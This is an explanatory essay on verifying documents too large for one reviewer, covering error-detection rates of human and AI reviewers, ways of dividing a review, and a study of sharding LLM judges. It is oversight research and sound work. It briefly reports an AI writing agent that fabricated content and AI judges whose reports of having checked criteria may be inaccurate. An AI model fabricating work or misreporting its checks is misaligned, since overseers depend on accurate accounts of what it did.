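# Verifying large documents that no single reviewer or agent can check in full

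## Why some documents cannot be checked by one reviewer

In a review, someone other than the author looks for faults in a piece of work before others rely on it. Scientific journals send manuscripts to peer reviewers, and software companies ask a second engineer to read each code change. Review usually assumes that one qualified person can read all of the work, but many things that people now need to check are too big for that. A safety assessment can run to hundreds of pages and draw on half a dozen sciences. No engineer will ever read all of a large company's codebase. The machine-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 is 17 million lines long.

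Organisations cope by dividing the work, and three terms help describe this process. The *artefact* is the finished thing under review, such as a report, proof, codebase or safety assessment. A *part verdict* is a reviewer's judgement on one part of the artefact, or on one question about it. A *composed assessment* is a judgement on the whole artefact, built from part verdicts.

Suppose an operator submits a 400-page safety report with 40 chapters. The chapters make 2,000 checkable claims in total, such as a measured failure rate or a step in a calculation. Forty specialists each review one chapter, about ten pages and fifty claims, and all forty approve. The official who has to sign off on the report needs a single verdict, so they must work out what the forty approvals establish about the report as a whole.

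How much one approval is worth depends on why a single reviewer cannot check everything. One reviewer lacks the time to check so many pages and the skill to judge so many fields. Attention is also a problem, because reviewers miss faults in passages they have read. Dividing the work among specialists plainly helps with time and skill, but it is much less clear that it helps with attention.

### Time and skill

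Peer reviewers in a trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) spent a little under two hours on a manuscript on average, whether or not they had received training, according to the review article *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a closer guide to the pace of careful checking. In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from reviews of research papers. They judged 908 of the criticisms twice, so each judgement took about seven minutes. At that rate, one reader would need about 240 hours, or six full working weeks, to check the claims in the safety report.

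One reviewer cannot check all of a large codebase. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes company repositories of millions to tens of millions of lines, where neither the AI agent that writes a change nor the person who reviews it inspects the whole system. Even the automatic tests can be too slow to run in full on every change.

More time would not give a reviewer the skills to check every part of a document. *The present and future of peer review* reports that journals already find it hard to recruit reviewers who can assess every facet of a single manuscript, and a manuscript is usually far narrower than a safety report. The codebases that Jarmak has in mind also span several programming languages, and no one person has permission to open every part, so a reviewer may be unable to open a component they are competent to judge.

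### Faults that readers pass over

To find out how much attentive readers miss, researchers plant known errors in a paper, send it out for review and count how many the reviewers report. The count gives an estimate of the *detection rate*, the chance that a reviewer who examines a passage containing an error notices it.

Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The study mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they cannot see the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports, and neither made any difference. The 221 reviewers who sent in a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and none found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

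A larger experiment was the BMJ training trial, first reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). Some reviewers attended a workshop, others used a self-taught package, and a control group got neither. The trial enrolled 607 reviewers and sent them the same three papers over its course, each paper with nine major and five minor methodological errors added. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues counted the errors that the reviewers reported. Training helped only slightly, and reviewers on average reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

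The error that reviewers caught most often was a biased procedure for assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others, who also found fewer errors overall. When approvals are collected chapter by chapter, they will probably also come disproportionately from reviewers who noticed fewer errors.

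In these experiments, the detection rate for human reviewers was between 25% and 33%. The experiments are old and cover one discipline. They also count only the flaws reviewers wrote down. Reviewers may have noticed more, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. This difference hardly matters for a composed assessment, because whoever assembles it has only the written reports.

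### What AI reviewers catch and miss

AI systems now do much reviewing, and in 2026 several groups gave them the same kind of test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers and ran twelve systems on them. The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions, which found 81% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. The worst, about 1%, came from a small model that its developers had trained specifically on peer reviews. Three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt differed by about 50 percentage points, so knowing that an AI reviewed a document is of little use without knowing which AI it was and how it was instructed.

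The best systems scored somewhat lower in other tests. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which covered eight fields, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest configuration caught 71.6% of the errors. It caught 85% of the flaws in experimental design but only 47% of the small changes to formulas, even though a reader can spot many of those changes by looking at a single equation. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of them, and together they caught 93. In all seven of the remaining cases, Litvak had deleted information that the paper needed.

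Skill also limits what a reviewer can catch. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the misrepresented citations in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics, which Zubeldia and colleagues attribute partly to the models knowing the machine-learning literature better. Their test also measured false alarms on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, false alarms made up less than 10% of the problems flagged, but the rate was much higher for complaints about mathematics. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

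These rates are well above the human rates from the medical journals, though the errors and papers were different, and stronger models have appeared since the tests. The figures may not apply to a 400-page report. AI models wrote many of the planted errors, which may make them easier for other AI models to spot than human mistakes. The papers were also short; Zubeldia and colleagues used none longer than 20 pages.

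Kim and colleagues set out to measure how good reviewers' criticisms of real work are, which planted errors cannot show because they reveal only what reviewers miss from a known list. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences, for which the journals had published the human reviews. Three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to supplementary files and code, and could make up to five criticisms each. Scientists then rated every criticism, human or AI, on whether it was correct, significant and supported by sufficient evidence.

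GPT-5.2 did better than the best human reviewer of each paper, with 60% of its criticisms passing on all three counts, against 48% for the human. Fewer of its criticisms were correct (86% against 92%), but the correct ones tended to matter more. The AI reviewers were good at laborious work. They opened the submitted code, checked statistical assumptions and noticed when the methods section did not match the results. One scientist said they did not regularly check the code because it takes too long. About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

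The AI reviewers failed most often because they did not know what a field treats as normal. GPT-5.2, for example, faulted a particle-physics paper for leaving out analysis details that the collaboration at CERN keeps in-house. The reviewers also reported that things were missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-quality paper had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper gives an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues trace such mistakes to the way an AI agent handles long material. Once it has read more than it can hold, it condenses the earlier text and loses details, so these mistakes are probably more common with longer artefacts.

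The three AI reviewers together also raised only 46% of the specific criticisms that a human reviewer made, although they commented on the same part of the paper in 83% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues found a related split in reviews of machine-learning papers, where humans wrote 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty and overall contribution. Human reviewers also missed most of each other's criticisms. On average, a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the first one's. Some of that is a difference in expertise or taste, but it still suggests that even a competent reviewer does not find close to everything that is wrong.

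Nobody knows how many faults the 82 papers contained, so the study cannot measure how many both humans and AI systems missed. A later comparison by two Harvard researchers, Gary King and Steven Worthington, has the same limit. Inside Higher Ed reported in *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (2026) that former journal editors preferred the AI review to the human one in 87% of the pairs they judged, but the better of two reviews can still miss most of the errors.

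### What full coverage leaves in place

People who describe a review usually report its *coverage*, the share of the artefact, or of the questions about it, that someone examined. Coverage can be lower than it appears. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, reads only the first 15 pages of a file, so its review of a 20-page paper covers three quarters of the pages. The last five belong to the *unreviewed scope*, which is everything in or behind the artefact that no reviewer examined. This can also include the data behind a table or the code behind a figure, because a reviewer can read every page without opening either.

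Suppose, though, that coverage of the safety report is complete and that a specialist reads each of the 2,000 claims once. Suppose also that 100 of the claims are false and that the reviewers have a detection rate of 30%, in line with the medical experiments. The expected number of false claims that remain is

remaining = faults × (1 − coverage × detection rate) = 100 × (1 − 1 × 0.3) = 70.

The reviewers find 30 of the 100 false claims and miss 70. If they had read only half of the report, they would have missed 85, so reading the other half catches only 15 more. Once they have read the whole report, only a better detection rate would help them catch more in a single round. At 81%, the best rate in the AI tests, they would still miss 19.

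The same arithmetic shows that a reviewer's approval of a chapter is weak evidence that the chapter is correct. If a chapter contains two false claims, and noticing one has no effect on noticing the other, the reviewer has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of missing both and approving the chapter. If the whole report contained only five false claims, the chance of catching all five would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

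One hundred false claims in 2,000 is a plausible assumption. *The present and future of peer review* cites a count in which 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals were incorrectly reported, even though the articles had passed review. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers.

*Assurance* is the confidence in a claim that the completed checks justify. In the example, the official can be fully assured that a specialist has read each chapter. The assurance that any given claim is true has risen from 95% to 96.5%, provided that the authors correct the 30 errors found. The official has almost no assurance that the report contains no false claims. All three levels of assurance rest on the same forty approvals, but a summary that reads "all chapters reviewed and approved" could lead readers to believe that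 the report contains no false claims.

### Output that outgrows its readers

AI adds to the problem because it produces work faster than people can read it, most clearly in software. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that developers with AI tools wrote about 30% more code, while the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. They found no statistically significant rise in the amount of software firms completed. The November 2026 update of their paper uses records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

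Having AI also do the reading does not obviously solve this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of changes. This is only a correlation, and the teams with the most changes to review may have been the quickest to adopt the tools. How the work is split may also matter, for instance how many separate verdicts a model must return in a single call (the call's *decision load*).

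In AI oversight, the consequences are more serious than slow software releases. If AI systems write the code and safety assessments for other AI systems, the people responsible will read a shrinking share of either. They will have to decide whether to deploy a system based largely on combined assessments, many of which are built from other AI systems' verdicts on individual parts.

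## Ways of dividing a review and what the division gains

In a *decomposed review*, several reviewers, or several calls to an AI model, each do a limited part of the work. The review of the safety report, in which forty specialists each read one chapter, is divided by passage. An organiser can instead divide a review by question, so that one reviewer checks the arithmetic throughout and another checks the citations. They can also divide it by expertise, sending each matter to someone who knows the field, or by access to information, deliberately giving reviewers different material. Many reviews mix these methods. The choice determines what each reviewer has seen when they approve something.

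### By passage

An early test of dividing a long text by passage involved summarising novels, not looking for faults. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted people to train and grade an AI model on whole books without having to read them. Reading a book took their paid raters more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. That is over 50 times as long as a single task in the divided version, which worked as follows:

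1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.)
2. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages in view as context.
3. The program joins these summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each batch, which leaves about 20 longer-range summaries.
4. The model repeats this, usually twice more, until one summary covers the whole book.

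The researchers trained a version of GPT-3 on human feedback at each level. People wrote summaries for the model to imitate and later chose the better of two summaries it had produced. Raters judged each summary only against the text it summarized. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries, so a rater could give high marks to a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier summary's mistake.

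Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were far worse than those written by people. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the output of any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from level to level. Judging the book summaries only by the scores for the parts would therefore have overestimated their quality.

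Some of the errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only that passage could easily have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues also point out that a theme can disappear altogether if it builds up through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

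Dividing the book made some errors easier to find, because a reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it through the levels of summaries to the original passage.

The method is now mostly of historical interest for summarising novels, because current models can read a whole book, while GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. But an official who reads forty chapter reviews instead of forty chapters is in much the same position as the raters at the upper levels. Wu and colleagues thought it might help to let raters consult the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but they did not try it.

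Newer systems often divide a review by both passage and type of error. *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues) describes a system that splits long chapters into pieces of 9,000 characters. The pieces overlap by 700 characters so that a cut is less likely to break up a code example. One AI agent checks each piece for factual errors, another checks it for technical errors, and a third then tries to filter out false alarms.

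On a 283-page computer science textbook, the technical agent produced 56 findings. An expert confirmed 35, called 13 debatable and rejected 8. All 18 reported syntax errors were real, but only 8 of the 18 contradictions were, perhaps because a syntax error is visible in a single line, while a contradiction depends on how two statements relate. Cristescu and colleagues did not measure how many errors the system missed. Their filter can also discard real errors, and the human reviewer never sees what it discards.

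### By question

Software engineers divided reviews by question long before AI reviewers existed. In *Active Design Reviews*, Parnas and Weiss (1985) describe a method they used at the US Naval Research Laboratory while redeveloping the flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft. In a conventional design review, the reviewers received a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead, sat through a presentation and then joined a group discussion. All the reviewers were responsible for the whole design, so they might not examine any part closely. Reviewers who had not understood the design could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

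In an active design review, the designers first write down the assumptions that the design depends on, for example that the system is always in at least one mode of operation. They then list the properties that need checking and set up a separate review for each. For the part of the software that communicated with the aircraft's devices, Parnas and Weiss describe four:

- A device expert checks whether the assumptions would still hold if a newer device replaced the current one.
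- A programmer who knows such devices checks whether the list contains every assumption that other programs need.
- An avionics programmer checks whether the assumptions are consistent with the functions that the software offers.
- A device programmer checks whether other programs could meet all their requirements with those functions alone.

The review has three stages. First, the designers give a short overview and assign the reviewers to sections. The reviewers then work through a questionnaire that they can answer only by using the document. Finally, the designers read the answers and meet the reviewers individually or in small groups, where reviewers may have to defend their answers.

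The wording of the designers' questions affects how closely a reviewer has to read. If they ask whether some assumption justifies a function, a reviewer who has barely read the document can say yes. Parnas and Weiss preferred to ask, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" To answer that, the reviewer has to point to something in the document, which the designers can then check. For the safety report, the official could ask a specialist which measurement supports the failure rate in chapter 12 instead of asking whether they approve the chapter. A specialist who had skimmed the chapter would struggle to name the measurement.

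Coverage also becomes easier to track. The device software had 23 submodules, and each needed all four kinds of review, which makes 92 checks. An organiser can lay these out in a grid and see which haven't been done. The grid leaves out any question that nobody thought to ask, so Parnas and Weiss also had a few people review the design as a whole.

They report finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts and did not run both kinds of review on the same design. They explain well why vague assignments fail, but they do not establish how much specific questions help.

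### By expertise

Parnas and Weiss could name someone able to answer each question. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider a harder case, in which the answer could lie in any of several fields and no specialist knows them all. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it is not heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to use many such partial answers to estimate how often an AI system is right.

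Yin and colleagues' method needs multiple-choice questions with *K* options, each belonging to a different specialist's field. For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct option. A "no" rules out one option, and Yin and colleagues call this a *complementary label*. The organiser then checks whether the AI system chose the option the specialist ruled out.

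If the system answered correctly, it cannot have chosen that option. If it answered wrongly, it picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist ruled out one of those at random, so the two coincide with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Let *A* be the system's accuracy and *q* the share of "no" answers for which the system avoided the rejected option. Then 1 − *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to

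*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If a system choosing among four options avoids the rejected one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the organiser needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many yes/no answers to get an equally precise estimate, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. That is nearly four times as many for four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

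When Yin and colleagues used enough "no" answers to match the precision of full ones, their estimates on four standard benchmarks came within about two to four percentage points of the accuracy they measured with all the correct answers. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from. The accuracy estimated from "no" answers alone was 10.8%, with a very wide margin of error, compared with 19.4% from full answers.

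Yin and colleagues simulated all the experts by generating their "yes" and "no" answers from the known solutions, so the experts never made a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that real experts can be biased or unsure and can have overlapping fields.

The method also produces only an average, so the official might learn that an AI system correctly answers 70% of the questions in some class, but not which of its answers are wrong. And it works only if exactly one option is correct. Yin and colleagues suggest using it to track down software bugs, with each team of engineers ruling out its own component. But if the bug lies in how two components interact, every team could rule out its own component in good faith.

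### By access to information

Sometimes organisers withhold material from reviewers on purpose. Journals do this when they hide authors' names, although in Godlee's experiment this made no difference to the number of errors reviewers found. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies the idea to a team of AI agents that writes documents. An agent called the Composer drafts the text. The Corroborator has access to all the sources and checks whether they support the draft's claims. The Critic cannot see the sources and judges whether the argument is coherent and complete. If a draft fails either check, the Composer revises it.

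The review is split because a reader who knows the sources finds it hard to judge whether the draft works on its own. A human reviewer told not to look something up can still do it, but in this system the software controls access, so the Critic cannot open the files.

Over 474 writing tasks, the Corroborator classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69% of the tasks, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. Quality scores rose by an average of 79% from the first draft to the accepted one. One task, writing a literature review from raw search transcripts, could not be done honestly. The system first made up content, but over five rounds of feedback it moved towards declining the task and proposing alternatives.

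These figures come from observing a system in use, with no comparison version in which both reviewers saw everything, so they cannot separate the effect of withholding sources from the effect of repeated feedback. The 52% is the Corroborator's own classification. All the agents ran on one family of models, Claude 4.5, and may have missed the same errors. The system wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. Waites presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments.

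### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020), a research organisation, used short arguments about film reviews to test whether reviewers who each see only a fragment can together judge the whole correctly. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. In both cases the expert argued for the claim, using a few subclaims and supporting each with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

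Other participants acted as judges, who each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations, while others saw the main claim with its subclaims, which they had to assume were true. Ought then combined the estimates with a weakest-link rule, which accepted the main claim only if the judges considered every step likely to hold.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the main claim, 65% when they also saw quotations that supported it directly, and 69% when the argument included subclaims. At its best, the step-by-step method accepted one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

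Those figures are probably too favourable. Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and three other choices for the version with subclaims gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims even when they were false. The results also do not show whether adding subclaims helped.

Under one of the less favourable settings, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One argument held that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and Ebert's excitement that the film was spreading, but none of them linked the two. Ebert was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out the gap in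 the argument because the rules allowed only quotations, and there was nothing to quote.

Lost context was a problem here too. Two quotations described a film's characters as "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim that they were in high school. Remarks scattered through the rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation could convey that.

The trial was small, and Ought's own staff, who knew its purpose, wrote both the claims and the arguments. They chose claims that suited short arguments. Even these simple arguments caused many errors, so the results give little reason to expect step-by-step judging to work on a long technical report without better ways to flag missing evidence.

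### Separating division from extra effort

None of these studies measured what dividing the work contributes by itself. A divided review usually takes more total effort than an undivided one, and the extra effort could explain any improvement. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of division from the effect of extra effort. Their judges were AI models that decided whether a piece of work met each criterion on a list. Human experts had already graded the work on the same criteria, so the researchers could measure how well the judges agreed with the experts.

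Akinwande and colleagues call the division "sharding". They compared four arrangements, or arms, which used the same model and the same evidence. Suppose a judge has to check the fifty claims in one chapter of the safety report, and an organiser can split them among five calls. If one call normally gets one unit of computing budget, the four arms look like this:

| Arm | Calls | Verdicts per call | Total budget |
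|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Single judge with full budget | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Pooled opinions | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Divided judge | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In the pooled arm, each of the five calls judges all fifty claims, and the organiser combines their verdicts on each claim. In the divided arm, each call judges a different ten of the claims.

The single judge with the full budget is the key control. The divided judge uses five times as much computation as the ordinary single judge, and that alone might explain any better result. The full-budget judge uses the same total as the divided judge and the same amount per claim, a tenth of a unit. They differ only in decision load, with the full-budget judge giving fifty verdicts per call and the divided judge giving ten.

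Akinwande and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose the experts pass 70 of 100 criteria. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 70% of the time, but its kappa is 0, because its verdicts contain no information about which criteria the experts failed. A judge that also passes 70 criteria would agree with the experts 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it agrees on 86, its kappa is (0.86 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement.

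### Results in research, law and medicine

The main test used PaperBench, a collection of attempts to replicate AI research papers. On one submission with 116 criteria, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, kappa (agreement with experts, corrected for chance) was 0.789 for the divided judge, 0.604 for the single judge and 0.598 for the single judge with the full budget. The extra budget therefore did not help the single judge. If judge and experts had each passed half of the criteria, these values would mean about 90% agreement for the divided judge and about 80% for the single judge. With eight criteria the gap was much smaller, at 0.748 for the divided judge and 0.708 for the single judge with the full budget.

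The researchers also used legal documents that lawyers had graded and clinical trials that experts had assessed for bias. All the judges were Claude models, from Haiku 4.5, the weakest, to Opus 4.8, the strongest. The table gives kappa for five of the comparisons.

| Work and judge | Divided | Single | Single, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research replication, 116 criteria, Opus 4.8 | 0.789 | 0.604 | 0.598 |
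| Research replication, 174 criteria, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.165 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| Legal work, 13 tasks, Opus 4.8 | 0.655 | 0.612 | 0.628 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions, Haiku 4.5 | 0.416 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.456 |

Dividing a review can improve a judge's performance without making it good. On the submission with 174 criteria, the divided judge did better than both single judges, but its kappa of 0.165 is still close to chance.

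The gain was smaller in the legal test, where the judges had the full contract in view, often tens of thousands of tokens long. A single Opus 4.8 judge did well with up to about twelve criteria per call and clearly worse with twenty. Dividing the criteria into groups of four improved kappa by 0.027 over the full-budget judge (95% interval 0.002 to 0.052). For the two weaker judges, the gain over the full-budget judge could have been due to chance variation between the thirteen tasks.

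In the clinical dataset, dividing the questions helped only the weakest judge, Haiku 4.5. The 22 standard questions about each trial overloaded it, and it did best with one question per call. The same questions did not overload Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. In a separate comparison, dividing the questions lowered Opus 4.8's kappa by 0.053 relative to the full-budget judge.

Division can also partly make up for a weaker model. On the submission with 116 criteria, a divided Sonnet 4.6 judge reached 0.75. The stronger Opus 4.6 reached 0.68 as a single judge and 0.75 with the full budget.

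The main comparison has a weakness, which is that the single judge may have had too few tokens to reason properly. This full-budget judge could write at most 8,000 tokens, or about 69 for each of the 116 criteria, while the divided judge handled one criterion per call and could use up to 1,500 tokens on each. The token limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because raising it alone changed kappa by no more than 0.04. The divided judge also did very well with much larger groups of criteria, and so with far fewer tokens.

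### How finely to divide

When Sonnet 4.6 judged the same submission in groups of 32 criteria, kappa was 0.860, compared with 0.734 for one criterion per call and 0.697 for a single call covering all the criteria. At the standard limit, the four calls for groups of 32 could write at most 6,000 tokens in total, fewer than the full-budget judge was allowed. Each call has to read the submission again, so these four calls used about one twenty-third as many input tokens as 116 separate calls.

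Akinwande and colleagues recommend groups of criteria sized to the judge's capacity. They do not establish why judging one criterion at a time gave worse results, but a judge may apply a more consistent standard when it sees related criteria together. The best group size will vary with the model and the work, so an organiser would have to find it by testing against expert grades.

A judge with a short list of criteria may not need division. The researchers had a single judge fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for every criterion. Like the questionnaires of Parnas and Weiss, this requires the reviewer to point to evidence. On the legal tasks, Sonnet 4.6 did as well with the table as with divided criteria. The table helped when the list was of moderate length but lowered the score when it was long. On the replication with 116 criteria, Opus 4.8 scored 0.570 with the table,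 0.619 as an ordinary single judge and 0.743 with the criteria in groups of four.

The researchers also tried dividing the criteria. One call split a criterion into two to four smaller checks, other calls judged each check against the work, and a final call combined the answers without rereading the work. With Sonnet 4.6 on the main submission, this raised kappa by 0.118 over ordinary division. But it lowered agreement in seven of eleven combinations of dataset and judge, by as much as 0.174 on the clinical trials. Many of the legal and clinical criteria call for an overall judgement, which the answers to a few narrow questions may not determine. The final call also had only the conclusions of earlier steps to work from, like Wu's raters at the upper levels.

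Having calls argue opposite sides and then reconcile their disagreements gave smaller gains than dividing the list, and it did not help on the legal tasks.

### Where division gained nothing

Dividing the review made no difference, or did slight harm, when each decision was easy to make separately. Opus 4.8 reviewed bundles of up to 64 software patches, each of which it could check by reading it directly. Its score measured how reliably it rated faulty patches as more suspect than sound ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single call scored 0.75 with 8 patches and 0.83 with 64. Splitting the 64 patches among four calls lowered the score to 0.76.

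Checking facts in short biographies against Wikipedia gave a similar result. At thirty facts per call, dividing the review changed kappa by 0.003 for Sonnet 4.6 and by −0.010 for Haiku 4.5, both within the range of chance.

In a third case, budget was the problem. Haiku 4.5 had to find the errors in lists of two-digit multiplications. An ordinary single call did badly on long lists, but a call with a larger budget and an instruction to work step by step found every error and raised no false alarms, even in lists of 64. Dividing the work is unnecessary when a larger budget and a better instruction solve the problem.

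### The capacity formula

To account for these differences, Akinwande and colleagues propose a formula for the probability that a judge flags a criterion that the work really fails to meet:

P(flag | failure) = ρ × *g*(*b*/*n*) × *h*(*n*).

Here *n* is the number of verdicts the call must return, and *b* is its budget. The factor ρ is the chance that the evidence can expose the failure. The factor *g* depends on the budget per verdict and rises or stays level as that budget grows. The factor *h* depends on the decision load. It stays near 1 until *n* reaches the judge's capacity and falls after that.

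A bigger budget for a single judge raises *g* but does not change *h*. Dividing the list lowers *n*, which raises *h* if the judge was over its capacity. If the judge was within its capacity, *h* was already close to 1, so dividing the list gains little.

The left-hand side of the formula is the detection rate from the previous section, which therefore depends on how an organiser divides the work. Suppose the evidence could expose 80% of the 100 false claims in the safety report and the budget is ample, so ρ is 0.8 and *g* is 1. If a judge returns so many verdicts per call that *h* falls to 0.5, it finds 40 of the false claims and misses 60. If the groups are below the judge's capacity, *h* is 1 and it misses only 20. Dividing the list differently would not help it find those 20, because the evidence does not expose them.

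The formula's support comes from the multiplication lists. Akinwande and colleagues varied the number of items per call and the token budget per item. Going from 8 to 32 items lowered agreement by about 30%, while an eightfold increase in tokens per item raised it by about 20%. Multiplying the two effects explained 91% of the variation. But an instruction to work step by step removed the problem entirely in this same kind of task, so the task is a poor model of a judge with a fixed capacity.

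The formula also conflicts with the finding about groups of 32. If *h* never rises with the number of verdicts, one criterion per call should work at least as well as 32, but one per call did considerably worse. The formula helps explain why budget and division are different remedies, but it is not precise enough for choosing a group size.

### What overloaded judges left unchecked

Akinwande and colleagues also ran an audit in which Sonnet 4.6, as the judge, had to state what evidence it had used for each verdict and whether it had checked the criterion. When it judged all the criteria in one call, it reported leaving 84% of its decisions unchecked on the submission with 174 criteria and 73% on another with 45. With one criterion per call, it reported checking every decision on the 174-criterion submission.

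When the judge decided without checking, it mostly rejected. It wrongly failed 74% of the criteria that the longer submission had met and 88% of those the shorter one had met, and it missed almost no real failures. The capacity formula does not fit this result well, because it describes failures that a judge does not flag. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that an overloaded judge relies on surface cues when it has not checked something, and that it tends to reject when there are no encouraging cues.

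These figures are the model's own reports and may be inaccurate. On the submission with 116 criteria, where division helped so much, the judge reported checking every criterion. Either that report was wrong, or a judge can check every criterion but judge them less well when there are many. An organiser should not treat a reviewer's report that it checked the full list as proof that the load was acceptable.

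Akinwande and colleagues also found that presenting the same work favourably could mislead overloaded judges. Dividing the review reduced this effect but did not reliably protect against persuasive arguments aimed at each criterion.

### Every call saw the whole submission

In all of these tests, the researchers split the criteria among calls and gave each call the full evidence, which was a research submission, a contract or a clinical trial report. This division by question is quite different from giving each reviewer a fragment to read.

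Applying the same method to the safety report would require each of the forty specialists to read all 400 pages, a total of 16,000 pages, before judging their own fifty claims. That may be practical with AI reviewers, but few organisations could ask human specialists to do it. The experiment therefore does not show that the original plan, in which each specialist sees only one chapter, is safe. It also tested no human reviewers, so it does not show how many claims a specialist can judge well in one sitting.

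The evidence on readers who saw only fragments is less encouraging. In the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Ought, the rest of the text sometimes contradicted a passage's obvious meaning, and neither the model that read the passage nor the people who judged the quotations could detect the contradiction.

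## What a partial check says about the unread rest

Some faults will go unreported whether reviewers read fragments or the whole artefact. Nobody can count those faults directly, but an organiser can sometimes estimate their number, or put an upper limit on it, from what the reviewers did see. Three methods work on ordinary documents: checking a random sample, comparing what independent reviewers found, and planting known errors. A fourth method, from theoretical computer science, works only on formal proofs, but it shows what a document would need for a few spot checks to be enough.

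### Random samples

Suppose the official picks 100 of the safety report's 2,000 claims at random and has specialists check them, and all 100 turn out to be correct. If a share *p* of all the claims were false, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones would be about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The official looks for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

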